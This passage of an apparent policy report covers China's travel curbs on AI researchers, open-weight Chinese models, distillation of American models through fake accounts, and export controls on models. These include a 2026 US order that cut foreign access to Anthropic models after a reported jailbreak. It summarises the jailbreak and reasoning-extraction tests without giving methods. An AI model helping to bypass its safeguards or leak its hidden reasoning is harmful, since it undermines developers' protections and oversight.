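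Much of this power already existed under the exit and entry law of 2013, which allowed ministries to stop citizens from leaving if they might endanger national security. In *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), CISTEC, a Japanese trade-security body, considers that the new regulation gives such exit bans a clear legal basis. The consultancy Trivium called the regulation another sign of how serious China is about stopping the transfer of key technology, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

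### The approvals that anonymous sources describe

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI professionals at private Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to travel abroad. Its sources said the restrictions covered founders, researchers and executives (ThePrint, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent*, 2026). Officials chose people by their importance to the country, not just by their rank or employer. Bloomberg didn't know how many people the restrictions covered, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Ghosh, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026).

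China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies. Applying such limits to private companies is unusual. Some AI engineers at private companies already had to report trips abroad, but they did not always need permission. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but had not banned them from doing so.

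On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. The authorities considered these executives' work critical to national security. 黃 (2026), in the Taiwanese summary *怕都跑去美國？*, stresses that the rule was not a complete ban and that nobody knew whether it covered every restricted person's family. Bloomberg's sources expected the list of people to grow, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

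An executive at a Chinese AI chip company gave Sing Tao Daily a partly different account. The executive and other staff with access to secrets had faced travel restrictions for several years, and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. But the executive's spouse and children could travel, and the children could apply to study abroad. This is one person's experience, but it supports the point that the rules vary from person to person.

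The September regulation doesn't contain these approval requirements. The Chinese lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026) note in *841 号令深度解读* that it creates no general duty to get permission before leaving. The reports of the requirements don't identify their legal basis. One possibility is the state secrets law, which requires people who handle state secrets to get approval before going abroad. Officials could extend that duty to a private AI company by treating its work as secret, though this would explain approvals for staff more easily than approvals for their children.

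### Manus

China used exit bans before it published the new regulation, as in the case of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Manus began in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. In December of that year, Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. The move and the sale would have given an American company technology developed by Chinese engineers, without anyone smuggling files out of China.

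Chinese authorities investigated Meta's purchase of the company and barred two of its founders from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report that Bloomberg cites. CISTEC dates the reported ban on the chief executive to March 2026. In April China's planning agency blocked the deal on national security grounds. Meta had to undo the completed purchase, and by late September it had begun separating the two companies' operations and data, 黃 reports. China also moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies.

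Manus's registration in Singapore didn't protect the deal because China still had power over people within its borders. Beijing had leverage over both Manus and Meta because two founders couldn't leave the country. Bloomberg's sources said the wider travel restrictions weren't necessarily connected to the case, and there is no public evidence that the case caused them.

Future founders may respond by starting their companies outside China, before they have any technology that the Chinese government wants to keep. They would also have to keep their senior people abroad, because China could stop visiting executives from leaving even if their company had its headquarters overseas.

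### Recruiting from abroad

China makes it harder for researchers to leave, but it also tries to attract them from abroad. Its best-known programme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and offered money and laboratories to scientists abroad who would work in China. Shi, Liu and Wang (2023) studied the branch for younger researchers in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents Program Been Successful in Recruiting and Nurturing Top-Caliber Scientists?*. They found that it attracted very good researchers, but generally not the very best. Those who returned published more than similar researchers who stayed abroad, mainly because they had more funding and larger teams.

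China stopped advertising the plan after American investigators began treating membership as a warning sign, but it kept recruiting. Reuters reported in *China quietly recruits overseas chip talent as US tightens curbs* (2023) that a successor called Qiming covered sensitive fields such as semiconductors. It offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home.

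In October 2025 China introduced the K visa for young foreigners in science and technology. Unlike most Chinese work visas, it doesn't require an invitation from an employer or other organisation in China. The visa began ten days after the American $100,000 fee took effect, but China had announced the visa in August, before the fee existed. Many Chinese people objected online because nearly one in five young people in China's urban workforce was unemployed.

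The K visa is unlikely to bring China many frontier researchers. The people Chinese laboratories most want to hire include Chinese citizens working for American companies, who don't need a visa to come home. Money, computing power and the freedom to leave again matter more to them. The new requirement to get approval for travel makes returning less attractive, particularly if it extends to a spouse with a career abroad or children at foreign universities.

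### Who leaves and who stays

Exit controls immediately benefit Chinese laboratories by keeping current experts in the country. The controls make it harder for American companies to hire away a whole team, and may keep unpublished methods in China for longer.

The harm comes later and falls mainly on people who aren't yet famous. A young engineer who stays in China and does well may lose the right to travel freely just as foreign employers become interested. The only sure way to keep the option of working abroad is to leave before becoming important. Bloomberg also says that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers. The most talented have the strongest reason to leave, because they are the most likely to end up on the list.

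About 6,000 of the NeurIPS authors in the 2025 study had a first degree from China, and 69% of them worked there. If that share fell back to its 2022 level, China would have roughly 700 fewer of these authors, twice the number who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. No study has shown that exit controls would have an effect that large, and the latest counts end before the controls began.

American restrictions make China's exit controls less likely to drive researchers away. A graduate of a Seven Sons university whom the United States won't admit loses less when Beijing also makes travel difficult. Britain, Canada and Singapore may still be open, but none has as many leading AI laboratories as the United States. If Washington made it easier for Chinese researchers to come and stay, China's exit controls would give more of China's ambitious researchers a good reason to leave early.

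The United States once used exit controls too, on Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket engineer at the California Institute of Technology. He lost his security clearance in 1950 when the government suspected him of communism. The government kept him from leaving for five years, then deported him to China, where he led its missile development. His case is extreme, and few researchers today could matter as much to a whole field, but it shows why expelling someone with rare knowledge can be worse for security than letting them stay.

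### Li's complaint and China's own rules

Li Qiang had reason to complain in July 2025. The American proclamation was five years old, and Rubio had threatened two months earlier to revoke Chinese students' visas. The studies of co-authorship suggest losing American partners harms some Chinese researchers, including many of the most productive.

But China was already discouraging leading AI researchers from visiting the United States, and it has since gone further. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) reports that Li signed the new exit regulation. He had also signed the decree that created the K visa. China's policy is consistent if the aim is to bring in knowledge and stop it from leaving, but that differs from the open exchange Li called for in Shanghai.

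China's published rule punishes only people who break the law, while the American proclamation excludes people for where they studied. Chinese officials could fairly point to this difference between the legal texts, but it doesn't apply to the reported approvals, under which an engineer who has broken no law may have to ask permission to attend a conference.

More exchange may also not give Chinese laboratories what they lack. Conferences and joint papers mostly spread knowledge that researchers are willing to publish, which Chinese laboratories can already read. To learn the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, Chinese researchers would have to work there for several years and then come home. American companies use secrecy agreements to try to stop them from sharing what they learned. If Chinese researchers need permission to go abroad and lose the freedom to travel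 when they return, fewer will go and come back, even if the United States lets them in.

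## Downloadable weights and distillation: how one developer's model helps another

Developers can learn from a rival's finished model without meeting the people who built it. If the rival has published the weights, they can download the model, run it and alter it. If it hasn't, they can put questions to the model and train their own on the answers, which is called distillation. Leading Chinese companies publish most of their best models. American companies and officials accuse several of these companies of distilling American models. If they did, that could help explain how they stay so close to the frontier with so few chips.

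### What a download contains

A company that has downloaded a model's weights can run the model on its own servers, where the developer can't read the company's data, change the model or switch it off. The company can also train the model further on its own documents. Researchers can study what happens inside the network, which an API doesn't let them do.

Downloading a model's weights also saves a developer the cost of the main training run. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). This became public only when an independent developer identified the base model.

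Weights alone don't reveal how the developer made them. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* distinguishes an open-weight model from an open-source one, whose developer also publishes enough information and code for outsiders to study and modify the whole system. Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data and failed experiments private. A company that downloads Kimi K3 can improve that model but doesn't learn how to train Kimi K4. Rival laboratories probably learn more about method from DeepSeek's detailed technical reports than from its weights.

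The user also has to supply the chips. The memory needed just to hold a model is:

Memory = parameters × bytes per parameter

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The table shows how much memory the model needs in three common number formats, and the fewest chips that could hold it in each.

| Format | Bytes per parameter | Memory, terabytes | H100s (80 gigabytes each) | B300s (288 gigabytes each) |
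|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 5.6 | 70 | 20 |
| 8-bit | 1 | 2.8 | 35 | 10 |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 1.4 | 18 | 5 |

At about $30,000 each, 18 H100s would cost $540,000. A working system needs more chips, because they must also store the context of every user's conversation. A mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce the memory requirement much, because each token may need different parameters, so all of them have to be in memory.

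Altering the model can take far more memory than running it. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips store not only the weights but also the planned change to each weight and a running record of earlier changes. For Kimi K3 that is about 45 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 560 H100s. Most companies avoid this by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of extra ones.

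A medium-sized company could therefore run Kimi K3, but almost no individual could. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports a similar point from a senior engineer at Z.ai. The engineer argued that publishing such models does little harm to China's security because most people lack the computing power to use them at a threatening scale, and the United States, which has that power, already has stronger models.

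### Why Chinese developers publish

Chinese developers publish their models' weights partly because they can't serve all their potential users. Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, a week after it stopped taking new subscriptions. Hosting companies elsewhere could then offer the model on chips that Moonshot can't buy. Kyle Chan told Scientific American that this gives a developer the use of "all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". Chan doesn't think the chip shortage fully explains the strategy. Meta had plenty of chips when it helped to popularise open weights with its Llama models in 2023.

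Developers also publish their weights to become known. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek released R1. Its product director, Li Zixuan, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that the company had realised it could win fame with an open model and still earn money from its API. Li added that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". Customers who worry about sending data to China can run an open model on their own hardware instead.

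Recruitment is another reason to release weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told 36Kr in 2024 that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that openness makes a company more attractive to join.

Outsiders also improve published models by adapting them to other languages, finding faults and writing software that runs them faster. The original developer can use much of this work for free. Chinese chipmakers benefit too, because they can use the weights to tune their own software to the model, which makes it easier for customers to leave Nvidia's CUDA software.

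China's cabinet has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Open weights also have security benefits within China, because government offices, banks and the army can run a downloaded model on a network with no outside connection and train it on secret data.

Releasing weights leaves a company with less to sell. Brookings notes that closed models have earned American companies far more direct revenue. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sold Qwen 3 Max only through its API. Alibaba's technical team reportedly wanted to release weights in full, while managers cared more about API revenue. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, is unsure whether Chinese developers' various ways of earning money from open models will last. Some of these developers have begun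 to require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has considered limits on the release of the most advanced models.

### How many people use Chinese models

Usage is hard to count because nobody has to report a download. The available figures measure different things.

| Measure | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models | March 2026 | over 100,000 |
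| Total downloads of open models | 2025 | Chinese models passed American ones for the first time |
| Chinese open models' share of queries on OpenRouter | late 2024 | near zero |
| The same share | mid-2026 | nearly 30% in some weeks |

The Qwen figure comes from *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. Luong describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to more improvements, which attract more users. But many modified versions are experiments or the same model in another format, so 100,000 versions represent far fewer than 100,000 products.

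OpenRouter gives developers access to more than 400 models, and the newsletter Memorandum reported its figures in July 2026. The 30% is a share of queries from all OpenRouter's customers, not just American companies. It probably overstates Chinese models' share of the wider market, because OpenRouter's users can easily switch to a cheaper model, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The figure also excludes companies that run downloaded models themselves.

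The same newsletter cites Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who estimated that an American start-up pitching with open-weight models has about an 80% chance of using Chinese ones. His estimate leaves out start-ups that use only closed models, so it is not a share of all start-ups.

For the joint House report published on 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and on China, obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. According to IANS, customised Qwen models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

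The chairmen compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. The company estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. A developer also can't withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded, so Airbnb would depend on China mainly for newer versions.

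### The American response

Few American companies offer a strong alternative. OpenAI and Google publish some open-weight models but keep their most capable ones closed. The American start-up Thinking Machines released its first open model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, the day before Kimi K3 came out. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* described powerful American alternatives that month as "still limited at best". The House chairmen found that the United States had no competitive open model at the price and performance businesses want.

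Their report makes 12 recommendations, summarised in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They include a national effort to build American open-weight models, an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

Axios reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List and drafted rules against Chinese open-source models, but officials who feared stifling innovation stopped these plans. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors, and OpenAI and Anthropic do stand to gain if customers lose access to cheaper open models.

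The companies with the best models earn their money by keeping them closed, so the chairmen's national effort to build an American open model would probably need public funding or a company like Meta or Nvidia that profits in other ways. A strong American open model would also help China, because Chinese developers could download it as easily as DoorDash could. DeepSeek has already built on Meta's Llama, publishing versions in January 2025 that it had trained on R1's answers.

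### How distillation works

The developer starts by collecting tasks, such as mathematics problems, programming assignments or questions from users. It gives them to a strong model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. After discarding wrong or poor ones, it trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest one token at a time. For each token, the training tries to reduce this number:

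Error = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. The error is 2.3 when p is 10% and 0.1 when p is 90%. Over many examples, the student's weights change until the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

If the teacher's weights are public, the student's developer can also see the probability the teacher gave to every other possible token, so the student learns more from each example. Customers of a closed model usually see only the chosen tokens, and the seller often hides the intermediate reasoning. With public weights, the developer can collect as many answers as its chips can produce, and no seller can cut off its access.

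Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. DeepSeek did something similar when it trained a single model to reproduce the work of its specialist models. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling its models without permission, which its terms of service forbid.

### How close a student gets to its teacher

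DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 compares two copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's size. DeepSeek trained the first on roughly 800,000 examples produced largely by R1, and the second by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the second copy and R1 was closed by the first, distilled copy.

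| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 | R1 itself | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78% |
| Programming | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 66% |
| Graduate-level science | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43% |

The student came closest in mathematics, where much of the skill is working patiently through a problem and checking the steps. It gained least in science, probably because those questions also require facts that a small model doesn't know. The student's ability matters too. A Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% in mathematics after training on the same examples.

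These results are close to a best case, because DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could use its complete reasoning. More extensive reinforcement learning may also produce similar results. In March 2025 Alibaba reported that a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way had roughly matched R1 in mathematics. Distillation can replace a good deal of trial and error, which uses a lot of chips.

Earlier work shows that a student model can look better than it is. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the largest student's score on factual questions fell from 20% before this training to 15% after it. The student had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its factual knowledge.

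When the researchers trained the same student on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions of that kind, it reached 27%, close to ChatGPT's own 31%. So distillation can transfer skill at the tasks the examples cover, but it does much less for other tasks. Today's Chinese models start with far more knowledge than those students had, so they can probably make better use of a teacher's answers.

The developer of a student model still has to build a good model first. In September 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, according to Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026). If each answer contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 46 billion, or 0.14% of the number used in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run. Even at 50,000 tokens per answer, which is possible for long programming tasks, it would be only 3.5%. Such a collection can't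 replace the main run, but it has nearly 30 times as many examples as DeepSeek used in its R1 experiment, so it could make a large difference to the later stages of training.

The teacher's answers also don't include its design, the code that trained it or the judgement of the people who ran the experiments. A student that only imitates its teacher has little chance of overtaking it, so a developer who wants a better model than the teacher needs another source of improvement, such as reinforcement learning, which takes more chips.

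### The dispute over Kimi K3

American companies had been making accusations for months before Kimi K3 appeared. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June, according to Tom's Hardware, it told senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges since April. Anthropic wanted the government's help, but Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in Fortune that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation.

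Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale. He also accused it of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into Kimi K3, and that researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot would have had time to use them.

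A short interval between the two releases makes heavy use of Fable less likely but doesn't rule it out. The main training run of such a large model takes months, so a recent American model could hardly have shaped it. But training on a teacher model's answers comes near the end and can take much less time. The interval also has no bearing on whether older Claude models were used.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the United States could sanction foreign models found to be stealing American intellectual property. He also suggested pressuring companies that use Chinese AI, saying, "You can’t use counterfeit goods", according to OODA Loop's *China’s ‘AI for All’ Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*.

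China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, describes this as the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusation against Moonshot. The ministry also called distillation a common practice, said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and accused Washington of a double standard.

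That charge is partly convincing, but the cases differ. A company that builds on published weights uses something the developer chose to give away, as Anysphere did. Anthropic's complaint is about fake accounts and a service it doesn't offer in China. Moonshot disputed that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance and credited changes to the model's design.

More accusations followed in the autumn. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Z.ai, in addition to the 23 million it attributed to Moonshot. Anthropic also accused DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot of mishandling users' data. According to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), Anthropic said that Chinese users' information had reached Claude during distillation. If that is true, Chinese companies were sending their own customers' data to an American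 competitor. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale.

The companies also made distillation harder. On 20 November OpenAI published results from its own tests of attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning. The attempts succeeded 54% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Hiding the reasoning hinders distillation because a student model learns much more from worked reasoning than from final answers alone. But rivals can still train on the final answers, and outsiders may find extraction methods that OpenAI didn't test.

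Six days later Reuters reported that the safeguards were slowing Chinese developers. Besides Z.ai's delay, the report cited one source who said that Moonshot had begun distilling Google and Meta models because it could no longer get enough from OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. If the report is right, an American company can do little on its own to prevent distillation, because a rival can turn to whichever strong model is least protected.

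### Whether Washington has punished anyone

By early December 2026 the US government had announced no sanctions on Moonshot, but it had taken several other measures that readers could easily mistake for punishment of distillation.

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies and investment funds under a law against the theft of trade secrets. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that the five had links to Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer convicted of stealing confidential files. Prosecutors would find it harder to treat a model's answers as trade secrets, since its developer sells them to millions of customers.

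The US government also ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry objected to both measures the next day, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

BIS added Megaspeed and its associates to the Entity List in November because of the risk of chip diversion, not because of distillation. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 and still built GLM-5.2.

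In late October, Moonshot launched an upgraded Kimi model with stronger coding and financial research skills, and said it had deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The House chairmen concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. The public evidence supports a more limited claim. Anthropic and OpenAI can count suspicious exchanges on their own systems, but they can't see what a Chinese company did with the answers. They also compete with the companies they accuse. Still, few companies would run thousands of fake accounts for data they didn't find useful.

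The best evidence that distillation matters is an anonymous account that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was delayed after distillation became harder. It is only one account of one model, but it describes an effect on a Chinese developer's work, which the counts of exchanges don't measure.

The pattern of Chinese results also partly fits distillation. A distilled model should do well on tasks that its examples cover and worse on others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did badly on CAISI's non-public tests, and in July Kimi K3 was far behind at attacking browsers, a task on which American models often refuse to help. But a model trained with too little computing power could show the same weaknesses. The gap in cyber skills may also not have lasted. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos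 Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release as too dangerous five months earlier.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes training three to five times as efficient, which would put Chinese developers eight to 12 months closer to the frontier than they would otherwise be. That estimate is probably too high, because the main training run still uses a large amount of computing power and there is no sign that distillation replaces it. A saving of several months seems more plausible, which is still large when the whole gap is only four to eight months.

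Much of the rest of China's progress does not depend on distilling American models. Chinese researchers developed DeepSeek's efficient designs, the engineering behind a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and the reinforcement learning that produced R1. Chinese laboratories also buy labelled training data from American firms, and the chairmen want the government to examine these purchases.

Open weights make distillation harder to stop. If one Chinese company distils an American model and publishes the weights of its own model, every other developer can download and distil that model without an account with an American developer. American safeguards would have to stop every company that publishes strong models from distilling American ones, since one success could help the others. But published Chinese models are months behind the American ones, so developers who learn only from them would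 fall further behind unless they found improvements of their own.

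## Export controls on the models themselves

In 2026 the US and Chinese governments extended their controls on chips and researchers to finished models. In June the US Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using two Anthropic models, but lifted the ban 18 days later. In October China's commerce and science ministries proposed requiring licences to transfer the most advanced Chinese models abroad, and immediately required exporters to register such transfers.

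The US government had planned a similar control before. The Diffusion Rule's limits on model weights would have applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, according to the law firm King & Spalding, but BIS never enforced them.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to selected customers. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the company received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the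 letter.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of export control powers against a particular frontier model. Anthropic's statement cites "national security authorities" without naming a specific provision. BIS can tell a single company by letter that a product now needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia's H20, and it probably used the same power here.

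The order went beyond the usual meaning of an export. People who use a model online receive only its answers, and BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export. An answer could contain controlled technical information, but the order covered all answers, even those on everyday topics. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same evening.

### Why everyone lost access

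Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, and a payment card shows which country's bank issued it, but neither shows citizenship. Blocking other countries would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* describes the global shutdown as the easiest option for a shared cloud service.

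Checking passports would help with individual subscribers, though it would reduce their privacy somewhat. It would be much harder with business customers, who connect a model to their own software through an API. Anthropic sees the customer's account but may not know which employee typed the request. Greenberg Traurig points out that requests can also come from automated agents, or from tools that switch to the newest model without anyone choosing it. The customer would have to check its own staff and contractors, and Anthropic would have to trust the results.

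Small error rates would also matter at this scale. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had the model. If 100 million of them were foreign and a check wrongly passed one in a thousand, 100,000 foreigners would still have access.

The order also interfered with Anthropic's own research, because foreign employees could not use the company's best models, even if they had helped build them. The ordinary deemed-export rule exempts permanent residents, but Fortune (2026) describes the order as covering all non-citizen employees. If that is right, an engineer with a green card could legally have worked with most controlled technology but not with Fable 5. Anthropic's statement did not give the number of staff affected.

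### What each side said

The administration feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, that is, bypass the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5 related to finding software flaws.

Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had turned up only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before release without finding a way to bypass them broadly. The company said no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

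Outsiders can't judge how serious the flaw was, because Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing it down and said the government had given the company only verbal evidence. But a nationality ban didn't fit the stated concern well, since the safeguards would fail for Americans too. The order removed the risk only because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. The order may also have kept some of the company's own safety researchers from working on a repair.

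### How the order ended, and what applies now

In late June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Having each organisation take responsibility for who logs in is more practical than checking millions of individuals. On 30 June the government relaxed the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic promised to give federal authorities early access to its frontier models for testing. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

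No published general rule seems to have replaced the order. In November 2026, BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule's control on weights and issued a rule that covers Chinese companies' use of chips, not foreigners' use of American models. American developers can therefore generally sell access abroad, except where sanctions or other controls apply. But the Commerce Department has shown it can stop a particular model within hours, and without a published test, developers can't predict what would lead it to do so again.

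The shutdown is also relevant to the dispute over whether Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for three days before the order and for about 16 days between its return and Kimi K3's release on 16 July. Moonshot therefore had fewer than 20 days to collect answers and train on them, unless it had some other access.

### China's consultations

By then, Chinese officials had met AI companies to discuss their own restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to a Reuters report of 7 July summarised by the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). They also considered making it a national security offence to steal or leak model technology.

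China's commerce ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights and the transfer of important training data, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. The ministry intended to let foreign customers keep using the models as a service. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

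The government had reasons for the proposal other than retaliation for the June order. An article on 凤凰网 by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, says drafting began in the first half of 2026. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, gives more weight to Meta's blocked purchase of Manus. The new controls would make it harder for a company to move its technology abroad as Manus did.

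### What Announcement No. 48 would control

China's commerce and science ministries jointly issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October (商务部, 2026). It proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in medicine and solar power. Companies may export restricted technologies with a licence but may not export prohibited ones.

The prohibited group includes models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", the most sensitive category. It also includes high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, and AI technology for generating malicious code. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, would be restricted whatever their size. Some designs for AI chips and the fast connections used in large computing clusters would also be restricted.

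南风窗 describes three further tests for large models, which appear in the announcement's annex. The core technology of a model would be restricted if the model meets any one of them:

- Training used at least 10^26 FLOP.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports the 2 trillion limit. Agents have separate tests, one of which covers planning technology that can break a job into a chain of at least 20 steps, get at least 80% of the breakdown right and complete at least 90% of the steps.

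Whether a company needs a licence would also depend on how it reaches foreign users. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The table applies the spokesperson's answers to a restricted model.

| What the developer does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Offers the model through an API, website, app or other online service | Not a technology export |
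| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not a technology export |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Export, needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Uses technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

An automatic licence is mostly a formality. The ministry says a company could essentially export as soon as it reports the transfer. Automatic licences would also cover some joint research abroad and work on international standards.

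Public comments closed on 15 November. There was no sign of a final catalogue by early December, so the licence requirements were not yet in force and the thresholds could still change.

### The registrations of DeepSeek and MiniMax

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including exports they had begun but not finished. The duty applies when a company:

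- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- licenses Chinese technology for use abroad;
- comes under foreign ownership or control, if it owns the technology;
- makes another kind of transfer that the ministry has told it to register.

The company has to report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price. It must decide for itself whether its technology is covered.

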